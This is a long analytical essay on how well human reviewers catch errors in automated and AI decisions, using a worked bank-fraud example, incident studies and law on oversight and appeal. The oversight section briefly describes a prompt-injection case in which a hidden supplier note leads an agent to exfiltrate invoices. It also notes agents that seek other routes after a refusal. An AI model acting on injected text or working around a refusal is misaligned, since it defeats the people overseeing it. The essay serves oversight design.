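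Catch rates are also modest when researchers plant errors in written work. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while objecting to 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely acted on what they noticed, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

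People sometimes leave errors in place because correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. At the bank, a form that requires one click to approve a freeze but a written justification to reject it would discourage rejections.

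### Rare errors and repeated approvals

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Expecting few errors may also make reviewers miss more of them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as the reviewers. Reviewers who were told that 3% of drafts contained errors, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the documents reached the client with a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up, and no wrong figure got through. People may react differently, but the experiment shows that a reassuring statistic can reduce checking.

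Improving the models makes the reviewer's job harder because wrong proposals become rarer. When one of the bank's models flags an account, the flag is wrong 85% of the time. If all three models must agree and their errors are independent, only 1.7% of flags are wrong. A reviewer who reads 24 files a day would then see about two wrong proposals a week. If she caught 13.6% of them, she would stop one roughly every 18 working days.

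Repeated approval prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not have made an informed choice.

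Organisations should be careful about treating past approvals as a sign of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver. If a system learned from those approvals which actions no longer need review, it would remove the checks that people had been too tired to carry out.

### Time pressure and blame

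ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that software at Cigna, a large American health insurer, checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was on a list accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that its system was designed to speed up payment.

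Cost explains this case better than automation bias does, because a doctor with 1.2 seconds and no file has nothing to weigh against the software's decision. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an individual denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. When a review costs as much as the claim, it is cheaper to pay the claim, as Cigna had previously done, but signing denials in batches removed the review and its cost.

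Even reviewers with enough time may hesitate to overrule the system because of the fear of blame that the EDPS describes. If a reviewer at the bank releases a fraud, the loss will be traced to her within days. A customer she wrongly froze will complain to the call centre, and she may never hear about it. If she hears only about the frauds she released, her safest choice is to approve every freeze.

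Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. That advice is compatible with the EDPS's warning if reviewers are held accountable for approvals as well as overrides. The bank could do this by showing each reviewer both the fraud she let through and the honest customers she blocked.

### What weak review does to the bank's thresholds

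Suppose the bank's reviewers stop 13.6% of wrongful freezes and, to be generous, never overturn a correct one. They then approve 86.4% of the wrong proposals. For an account with probability p of fraud, the expected cost of a review in euros is

18 + 0.864 × 900(1 − p) = 18 + 777.6(1 − p).

This gives two new thresholds:

- Review is cheaper than doing nothing when 18 + 777.6(1 − p) < 600p, so when p is above 58%.
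- Review is cheaper than freezing without review when 18 + 777.6(1 − p) < 900(1 − p), so when p is below 85%.

The review band has shrunk from 3–98% to 58–85%. Below 58% the bank should do nothing, and above 85% it should freeze the account without review. The same calculation for other catch rates gives:

| Catch rate | Review band | Most that a review can save |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% to 98% | 342 euros |
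| 89% | 17% to 98% | 302 euros |
| 50% | 45% to 96% | 162 euros |
| 13.6% | 58% to 85% | 31 euros |
| 5% | None | Nothing |

At 5%, the rate to which Anthropic's testers fell after 50 prompts, there is no account for which review is the cheapest choice.

Weak reviewers do the most damage on flagged accounts, where the bank seems to need reviewers most. An account flagged by one model has a 15% chance of being fraudulent. Sending it to a weak reviewer has an expected cost of 679 euros, compared with 90 euros for leaving it alone. If a weak reviewer handled all 585 of one model's daily flags, the total cost would be about 401,000 euros a day. It would be 16,530 euros with perfect reviewers and 60,000 euros if the bank ignored fraud altogether.

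The rule of requiring two flags before a review looked safe on the assumption that reviewers catch every wrong proposal. It would then cost 4,700 euros a day if the models' errors are independent, and 7,500 if customers abroad cause errors in all three models. If reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong proposals, the daily costs rise to about 60,500 and 182,000 euros, both worse than doing nothing. Reviewers would have to catch at least 74% of wrong proposals for the rule to be better than doing nothing in both cases.

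Two of the assumptions are questionable. A tester's glance at a prompt costs far less than a 20-minute review, but even free weak review would be worse than doing nothing for accounts below 56%. Real reviewers also overturn some correct freezes. If they released 8% of the real frauds, the band would shrink to about 1.4 percentage points (59.8% to 61.3%).

The bank's reviewers may well have a catch rate above 13.6%, since they have a whole file and time to read it. But the bank can't assume this, so it should measure their catch rate and use it to set its review band.

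### Why override rates can mislead

The override rate doesn't show whether review works, because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. Organisations are tempted to use it as evidence anyway because overrides are easy to count. Suppose two reviewers check the same 585 flags and each overturns 60, an override rate of about 10%. The first overturns only wrongful freezes of honest customers, which prevents 54,000 euros of harm. The second overturns 42 wrongful freezes and 18 correct ones, which prevents 37,800 euros of harm but causes 10,800. The second reviewer's net benefit is 27,000 euros, half that of the first.

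The approval figures for Claude Code have the same weakness. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user might also approve 97% of prompts. The evidence that people are careless comes from the planted commands. Users reject 39% of plans, but they may often do so because they want something different rather than because they have found a danger.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that several treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight. Green argues that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges often disregarded recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of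 AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time. It also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. A 30% override rate alone doesn't show whether the judges behind it are among those who outperform the algorithm.

Green concludes more broadly that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because the requirement reassures the public about a flawed algorithm and shifts blame from the managers who chose it to front-line staff. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it, and that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should publish evidence that its form of oversight works and obtain public approval.

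Green's evidence does not show that human review must fail. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The experiments below also found large differences between review designs, which strengthens Green's case for testing reviewers before relying on them, because a design that looks reasonable may have a catch rate of 14% or 76%.

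### Ways to raise the catch rate

Giving reviewers better evidence is one of the best-supported ways to help them catch wrong decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a plain approval prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

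Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals stopped | Legitimate proposals refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
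| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe proposals in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of proposals are unsafe. If the catch rates and wrongful refusals carried over to the bank, replacing the short description with the fullest screen would widen its review band from 49–85% to 32–87%.

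The fuller screens showed facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. The bank's reviewer also needs an independent source, such as the branch note or a confirmed change of address. A longer explanation from the models that raised the flag would only repeat the information that led to the wrong flag.

Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but it does not eliminate the problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified something themselves before seeing advice from an AI system. They still switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

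The bank would have to adapt this method, because a reviewer knows that a model flagged every file in her queue. Mixing in ordinary accounts would hide the model's verdict until she had recorded her own. It would also give her practice with legitimate activity, which reviewers need by Bainbridge's argument, but she would have to spend more time reading.

Urging people to be more critical seems to achieve little. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* found no significant difference in errors between groups of radiologists primed with different attitudes to AI. Green also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

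An organisation can measure its catch rate directly by planting test cases, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The bank could take accounts that investigators have confirmed as honest, add a false flag, and put them in the queue with the freeze command disconnected. With 100 such cases, it could measure a catch rate of 50% to within about 10 percentage points. If 14 reviewers each received one case a day, this would take eight working days. Measuring a single reviewer's catch rate as precisely would take 100 working days at the same pace.

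*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate how many natural errors reviewers catch. The bank should therefore base its test cases on wrongful freezes it has actually made, with the details changed, rather than inventing them. Regular test cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for using them to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

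The fall from 17% to 5% suggests limiting how many decisions each person makes in a row, although Anthropic did not test whether a break would restore the catch rate. Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for what the assistant could always do, never do or do only after asking. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group's rate of blocking actions that went beyond the request was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action separately. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

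The bank's limit should leave reviewers enough time for each file. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each file reads 24 in an eight-hour day and doesn't reach her fiftieth until the third day. If the queue grows and she still has to clear it by evening, she will go back to approving files in batches.

Reviewing a whole plan instead of its separate steps is promising, but the evidence is indirect. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but nobody planted dangerous plans to measure how many users would catch. A plan can reveal a harmful combination of harmless steps, as in the auditor example. Reviewing the plan can also help with another problem that participants described in *Let the Agent Do It?*. When an agent is refused one step, it looks for another way to reach the same result.

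Yan's results are a reason for caution about deciding in advance, but those participants wrote general rules for kinds of action, whereas a plan covers one specific task. Yang and colleagues stated the limits of specific tasks by adding the missing rules to their requests, and the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The rules came from the answer key, so they were complete, which a user's own instructions often won't be.

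At the bank, a reviewer could approve a plan to hold the 8,000-euro payment, phone the customer, and freeze the account only if the customer can't explain the transfer, for example as payment for a car. She would decide once, with the whole case in front of her.

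## Where to place people and automatic limits

A reviewer can approve one customer's plan just before the bank acts on it. People can also write the freezing rule months earlier, watch the day's totals, or check a sample of freezes the following week. People miss errors at all of these stages, so the bank also needs limits that work when nobody is paying attention.

### Five places for human judgment

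| Where people judge | What they can catch | What they tend to miss | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the trigger rule in advance | A bad trade-off between wrongful actions and missed cases | Circumstances the authors didn't foresee | Speed matters, the signal is well tested, and a mistaken action does little harm |
| Approving each action | Facts about the case that the model lacks | Errors that look plausible to a tired or hurried reviewer | There are few cases, time to wait, and severe or irreversible actions |
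| Vetoing during a delay | Errors that someone notices in time | Every case that nobody opens | Most proposals are right, and doing nothing is worse than a mistake |
| Watching totals | Sudden waves of errors | Isolated errors, and errors present from the start | Volume is high and people can undo the actions |
| Auditing afterwards | Steady errors, and missed cases if the sample includes them | Any error in time to spare the person affected | Actions are reversible and the truth emerges later |

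In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match the form of oversight to the level of risk. They want a person involved in each decision where that could prevent harm, for example to patients. For lower risks, they recommend monitoring with occasional intervention, and give financial fraud detection as an example. But fraud detection is low-risk only if a flag just alerts a reviewer.

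A more useful quantity is the harm a system can do before somebody stops it, which is the number of wrongful actions per hour, multiplied by the cost of each and by the hours the system keeps running. Suppose a data fault at the bank makes all three models flag 10% of honest accounts. The bank would wrongly freeze 990 accounts that day, or about 41 an hour, at a cost of 37,000 euros an hour. Stopping the system after ten minutes would limit the damage to about 6,000 euros, while stopping it after eight hours would leave 297,000 euros of damage.

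### Aid released by a forecast

Humanitarian agencies have usually raised and allocated money after a disaster. In anticipatory action, they agree beforehand that a certain forecast will release a certain sum. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the largest funder of this work. According to CERF (2025), each plan has a forecast trigger, a list of agreed activities, money set aside to pay for them, and a way of learning from the result. The UN's emergency relief chief typically endorses a plan for two years at first, which limits the fund's exposure.

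CERF activated such a plan for Cuba in October 2025, within four minutes of the forecast for Hurricane Melissa reaching the agreed thresholds. This released $4 million five days before the storm hit. Nobody had to debate the payment that day because the people responsible had already debated it when they wrote the plan.

Jamaica had no such plan. On 23 October, analysts tracking the storm for Cuba and Haiti noticed that it also threatened Jamaica, and CERF put the country on a watchlist. Jamaica also received 4 million dollars, but only after the storm struck on 28 October. CERF believes the early warning still saved several days. The analysts caught a case that no rule covered, but the response was slower than where a rule applied.

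People exercise most of their judgment when they set the trigger. *Anticipatory action* (2022), an article by staff of OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, explains that the trigger's settings reflect whether planners would rather avoid paying when no disaster comes or failing to pay when one does. Planners use past forecasts to estimate how often a trigger would have led to each error.

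A drought plan for Chad releases aid money when a forecast gives at least a 42.5% chance of below-average rain in at least a fifth of the region. This threshold can be much lower than the bank's 98% because a mistaken aid payment does far less harm than a mistaken freeze. As a backup, planners check in September how much vegetation has grown, so the plan can still release money if the forecast missed a drought.

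Some plans start with a partial release of money. In Nepal, an early forecast releases a small percentage for preparations, and a second trigger releases the rest, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. In Bangladesh, the UN approved a flood plan on 26 June 2020. A ten-day forecast automatically released the first money on 4 July, and full activation followed on 11 July, according to the Centre's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

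Some evidence suggests that the speed helps. *Anticipatory action* cites an evaluation in Bangladesh in which households given cash before extreme flooding were eating better three months later than households without it. The effect was largest for those who received the money earliest, though the article calls the evidence on timing slim. Agencies activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost 120 million dollars, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

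Planners of forecast-triggered aid have two options that the bank lacks. They can choose activities that do some good even if the disaster never comes, such as giving cash to very poor families, whereas a wrongful freeze helps no one. They can also choose not to automate. OCHA wrote no formal flood trigger for South Sudan because it had no validated flood forecasts, so its staff used the available data to judge when to act. Triggers also work poorly when crises overlap, such as drought and conflict, because nobody can yet forecast how they will interact.

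The bank could still copy two of the safeguards. OCHA's staff recommend reviewing each trigger after the risk season to establish whether the decision to act or not was right. The bank could also make its approval of the freezing rule expire after a fixed period, as CERF's endorsements do, so that the rule could not run for years without review.

### Approving an action or only objecting to it

Approval and veto differ most when there are more cases than people can read. On a normal day with independent errors, all three models flag about 74 accounts, and four reviewers, who can together read 96 files a day, can read them all. On the day of the data fault, all three models flag 1,063 accounts (990 honest and 73 fraudulent), and the reviewers leave 967 unread.

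If a freeze needs approval, those 967 accounts stay open. About 66 of them are fraudulent, and the bank loses 40,000 euros. If instead each freeze takes effect after a delay unless someone objects, the bank freezes all 967, including about 901 honest customers, at a cost of 811,000 euros. The staff, the models and the reviewers' skill are the same in both cases.

A veto is the better design when an action should go ahead if nobody responds. If a hurricane forecast arrives on a Sunday and nobody is in the office, the aid payment should still go out. At the bank, holding outgoing payments would prevent most of the fraud losses during the delay.

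### Watching totals and auditing afterwards

Someone who watches totals would have a good chance of spotting the data fault, since unanimous flags would jump from about 3 an hour to 44. She would probably miss the wrongful freezes of customers who have moved abroad unless she compared the total with the number of frauds the bank expects, because those freezes happen every day.

She also can't see one or two wrongful freezes a day among 74, so the bank needs an audit in which investigators open individual files. If 1.7% of freezes are wrong and investigators reopen ten a day, they will find a wrongful one about every six days. That is too late for that customer, but it may reveal a cause the bank can remove before it affects others.

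### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act does not generally prescribe any one of these placements. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

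The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Overriding an output suits a reviewer who approves each action, while a stop button suits someone monitoring the system as it runs. The mention of reversing an output suggests that some systems may act before a person reviews the output.

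Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. The bank's batch supervisor could satisfy a checklist about training, authority and a stop button despite having only 12 seconds per account.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do some of the most harm in these areas. According to the Act's explanatory recital, reproduced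 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

If each reviewer is weak, adding a second still lets most false matches through. Two reviewers who each independently stop half of all false matches will together stop 75%. If each stops only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, together they stop 25%. That share will be lower if they tend to make the same errors or if one sees the other's answer first.

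Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This law is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
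| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates come from a summary by the law firm Cooley. Systems already in use before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also moved machinery under separate rules, which the European Commission must align with the Act by August 2028.

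The bank would need a way to stop the system even if Article 14 didn't apply to its freezes. It may not apply, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

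The program split customers' orders into smaller ones. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace the old function and reused the same software switch to turn it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached that server activated the old function, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had a working counter. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

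Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the firm's limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

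Knight's staff noticed the problem, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

An automatic limit would have worked much faster. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the program that sent orders. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking a simpler check, which would have compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it.

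Knight had installed the code in stages, a few servers at a time, from 27 July. But the trading scheme the code was for didn't start until 1 August, so Knight had little chance to see the fault during the earlier stages. A staged release is useful only if each stage handles real cases and somebody checks the results before the next one.

Knight had also failed to learn enough from an earlier loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send wrong orders. An audit limited to preventing a repeat of one accident can easily miss problems that could cause a different one.

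Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to the markets, according to the SEC (2013) press release. The program at fault followed fixed instructions and contained no AI model. So even if the bank's models are excellent, the software that carries out their decisions could fail in a similar way.

### MCAS and the danger of acting repeatedly on one sensor

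Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It responded to a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), found that wrong data from a single sensor had activated MCAS.

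The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a further fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer counter the effect with the control column alone.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure while it worked on a lasting solution. The second crash happened four months later. The FAA then required a design in which safe flight after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

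- It compares both of the aircraft's sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts once, and can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft with the column.

When the sensors disagree, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and informs the crew, according to the training company Sassofia (2020). This is a safe default because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out. But an emergency brake that shut down whenever its sensors disagreed might leave the driver without help just before a collision.

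Comparing the sensors also can't detect a common-cause failure, such as a repair shop calibrating both wrongly. On the aircraft in the first crash, a repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor, and nobody had noticed. The FAA therefore also required airlines to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again, and the repair instructions now include an independent final check.

The other two changes to MCAS would still help if both sensors were wrong, because they limit what the function can do whatever causes the error. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person in an unusual situation. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty will carry on unless someone has designed it to stop or signal for help.

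### Routing and limits at the bank

The bank already knows that its models misjudge customers who have recently moved abroad, so it can write a rule in advance. Software would send every customer with a confirmed recent move abroad to a reviewer. At 198 customers a day and 20 minutes per file, the reviews would take 66 hours a day, which is the work of about eight people, and cost around 3,600 euros. Wrongly freezing the accounts of all 198 customers would cost 178,000 euros. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of the wrongful freezes, 171 of the 198 customers would still lose access to their accounts.

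Suppose that all three models still wrongly flag 1 honest account in 10,000 for a reason nobody has discovered. That causes about one wrongful freeze a day, and the models' independent errors add 0.28. If the models catch the same 73 frauds, about 1.3 of the day's 74 automatic freezes are wrong and 98.3% are right, just above the action threshold of 98%. If all three wrongly flagged 2 in 10,000, only 97% would be right, and the bank should have people review these accounts as well.

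Routing doesn't help with the data fault, because those 990 customers haven't moved. A cap can limit the damage even though nobody foresaw the cause. If the software may freeze no more than 100 accounts a day, it would wrongly freeze at most 100, and probably about 93, because some of the accounts would be fraudulent. If frauds arrived independently of one another, the cap would be exceeded on normal days less than once a year. But fraud often comes in waves, so the bank should expect to reach the cap more often.

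If the software did nothing after the hundredth freeze, criminals could set off 100 freezes in the morning and steal freely in the afternoon. It could instead hold individual payments, at a cost of 20 euros to each honest customer. With this fallback, the fault would cost about 108,000 euros, compared with 891,000 without a cap.

The bank could also let the software hold payments but leave every freeze to a person. The fault would then cost the 990 honest customers 19,800 euros in total, provided that reviewers froze none of them. On an ordinary day, though, the bank would lose some of the benefit of acting immediately against the 73 frauds.

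A daily cap can still allow a lot of harm in the first few hours. An hourly cap of 10 would take effect within about 14 minutes of the fault, but if it reset every hour, it would allow 240 freezes a day. A circuit breaker would stop automatic freezes after the first 10, about 9 of them wrongful, until a person restarted them. Assuming independent arrivals spread evenly over the day, it would also trip by chance three or four times a year.

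Staged release would help with new models or software. If the bank first let an update act on 1% of accounts, the same fault would wrongly freeze about 10 customers a day. But an error that affects 1 honest account in 10,000 would appear in that group only about once in 100 days, so the bank would learn little about rare errors from a first week without problems.

Staff also need a stop switch for problems that no automatic limit detects. It should disconnect the freeze command and leave the models running, so people can still see the flags. Stopping all automatic freezes would cost up to 1,800 euros an hour in fraud, or about 300 if the software kept holding payments. The bank should tell staff these figures in advance and let them use the switch without asking a manager, because an hour of the data fault costs 37,000 euros.

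Restarting automatic freezes should be harder than stopping them. After the circuit breaker trips, two reviewers could divide the 10 frozen accounts between them and finish checking them in under two hours. If they found that nine belonged to honest customers, they would know to leave the freeze command off and look for the fault.

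## Notice, appeal and repair for the people affected

A circuit breaker that trips after ten freezes in an hour does nothing about a single wrongful freeze. The customer whose card stops working is usually the first to learn of it. He also knows things that aren't in the models' data, such as that the 8,000 euros came from selling his car. He can get the mistake corrected only if he knows about the freeze and the reasons for it, and can reach somebody with the power to lift it.

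A message such as "We have restricted your account for security reasons" gives the customer nothing to dispute. The bank could instead text him that it froze the account at 14:05 because a stranger had paid him 8,000 euros and, two hours after that payment, most of the money had gone to a new payee. It could also ask him to send the contract if he had sold something, and give him a phone number that a reviewer answers.

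Quick review matters because the harm from a wrongful freeze grows while the affected person waits. Suppose a freeze costs 100 euros at once and 200 euros for each day it lasts. Over the usual four days it costs 900 euros, but if a reviewer lifts it after one day, it costs 300.

A quick appeal process could therefore justify a lower action threshold, but only if people use it. If 90% of wrongly frozen customers appealed and won within a day, the average harm would be 360 euros and the threshold would fall from 98% to 95%, ignoring the cost of handling the appeals. If only 10% appealed, the average harm would still be 840 euros and the threshold would stay close to 98%.

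### The right to a human after the decision

UK guidance keeps human intervention, which the person affected requests after an automated decision, separate from meaningful human involvement beforehand. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out four safeguards from Article 22C of the UK GDPR. An organisation must:

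- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations, which means giving their side and adding evidence
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest the decision

The information given to the person affected has to explain the individual decision, so repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. That person also has to be able to start the review, so spot checks don't count as human intervention. The organisation must respond to a request without undue delay and within one month, but can take two more months if the request is complex.

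That time limit is far too long for a frozen account. If the bank took 30 days to lift a wrongful freeze, the harm would reach 6,100 euros, almost seven times the figure it used to set its thresholds.

The distinction between involvement and intervention also means that the four safeguards don't apply to a freeze if a reviewer was meaningfully involved in it, even though trained reviewers with enough information still miss many errors. The bank should offer the same appeal to every customer whose account it freezes, whether or not a person approved the freeze.

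The safeguards are law, but the ICO's explanation of them is still a draft. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the safeguards don't apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the new law as replacing a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". Appeals therefore matter more, because more of the protection now depends on people noticing a bad decision and objecting to it.

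Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision when a company relies on the exception for contracts or explicit consent. If the company relies instead on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The Digital Omnibus could still change Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped the proposal to weaken the article.

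### What counts as an explanation

A customer can't contest a decision if the company won't explain how it was made. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025 in a case against the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

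An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving a woman meaningful information about the logic of an automated credit decision about her. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the company had to tell her. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

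At the bank, such an explanation might be that the models would not have flagged the transfer if the customer had paid the payee before. He could then check whether the payee was new. He might have paid the same car dealer from an old account, or the dealer might have changed banks.

The Court also limited when companies can refuse access because of trade secrets. A company that wants to protect them must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This helps people like OQ in the SCHUFA case, though they may have to wait a long time while an authority weighs their interests against the company's.

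### California: opt out or appeal

In California, people may be able to refuse an automated decision before it is made. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology.

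The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare, if no person was properly involved. A business must tell people beforehand how it uses the technology and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The appeal must be easy to make, and the reviewer must consider any information the person supplies. There are also exceptions for some hiring, admission, pay and work-allocation decisions.

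Afterwards, people can ask for the output about them, the logic that produced it and how the business used it. But the business may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court, so the right is weaker here than under the EU ruling. It may also withhold information if disclosing it would weaken its defenses against fraud.

The opt-out has no general exception for fraud screening. Suppose a large landlord uses software to reject applicants suspected of using false identities. Letting those applicants opt out would defeat the purpose, so the landlord's practical choice is to offer a human appeal. An ordinary freeze on a bank account may fall outside these rules, because California's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that federal financial-privacy law covers.

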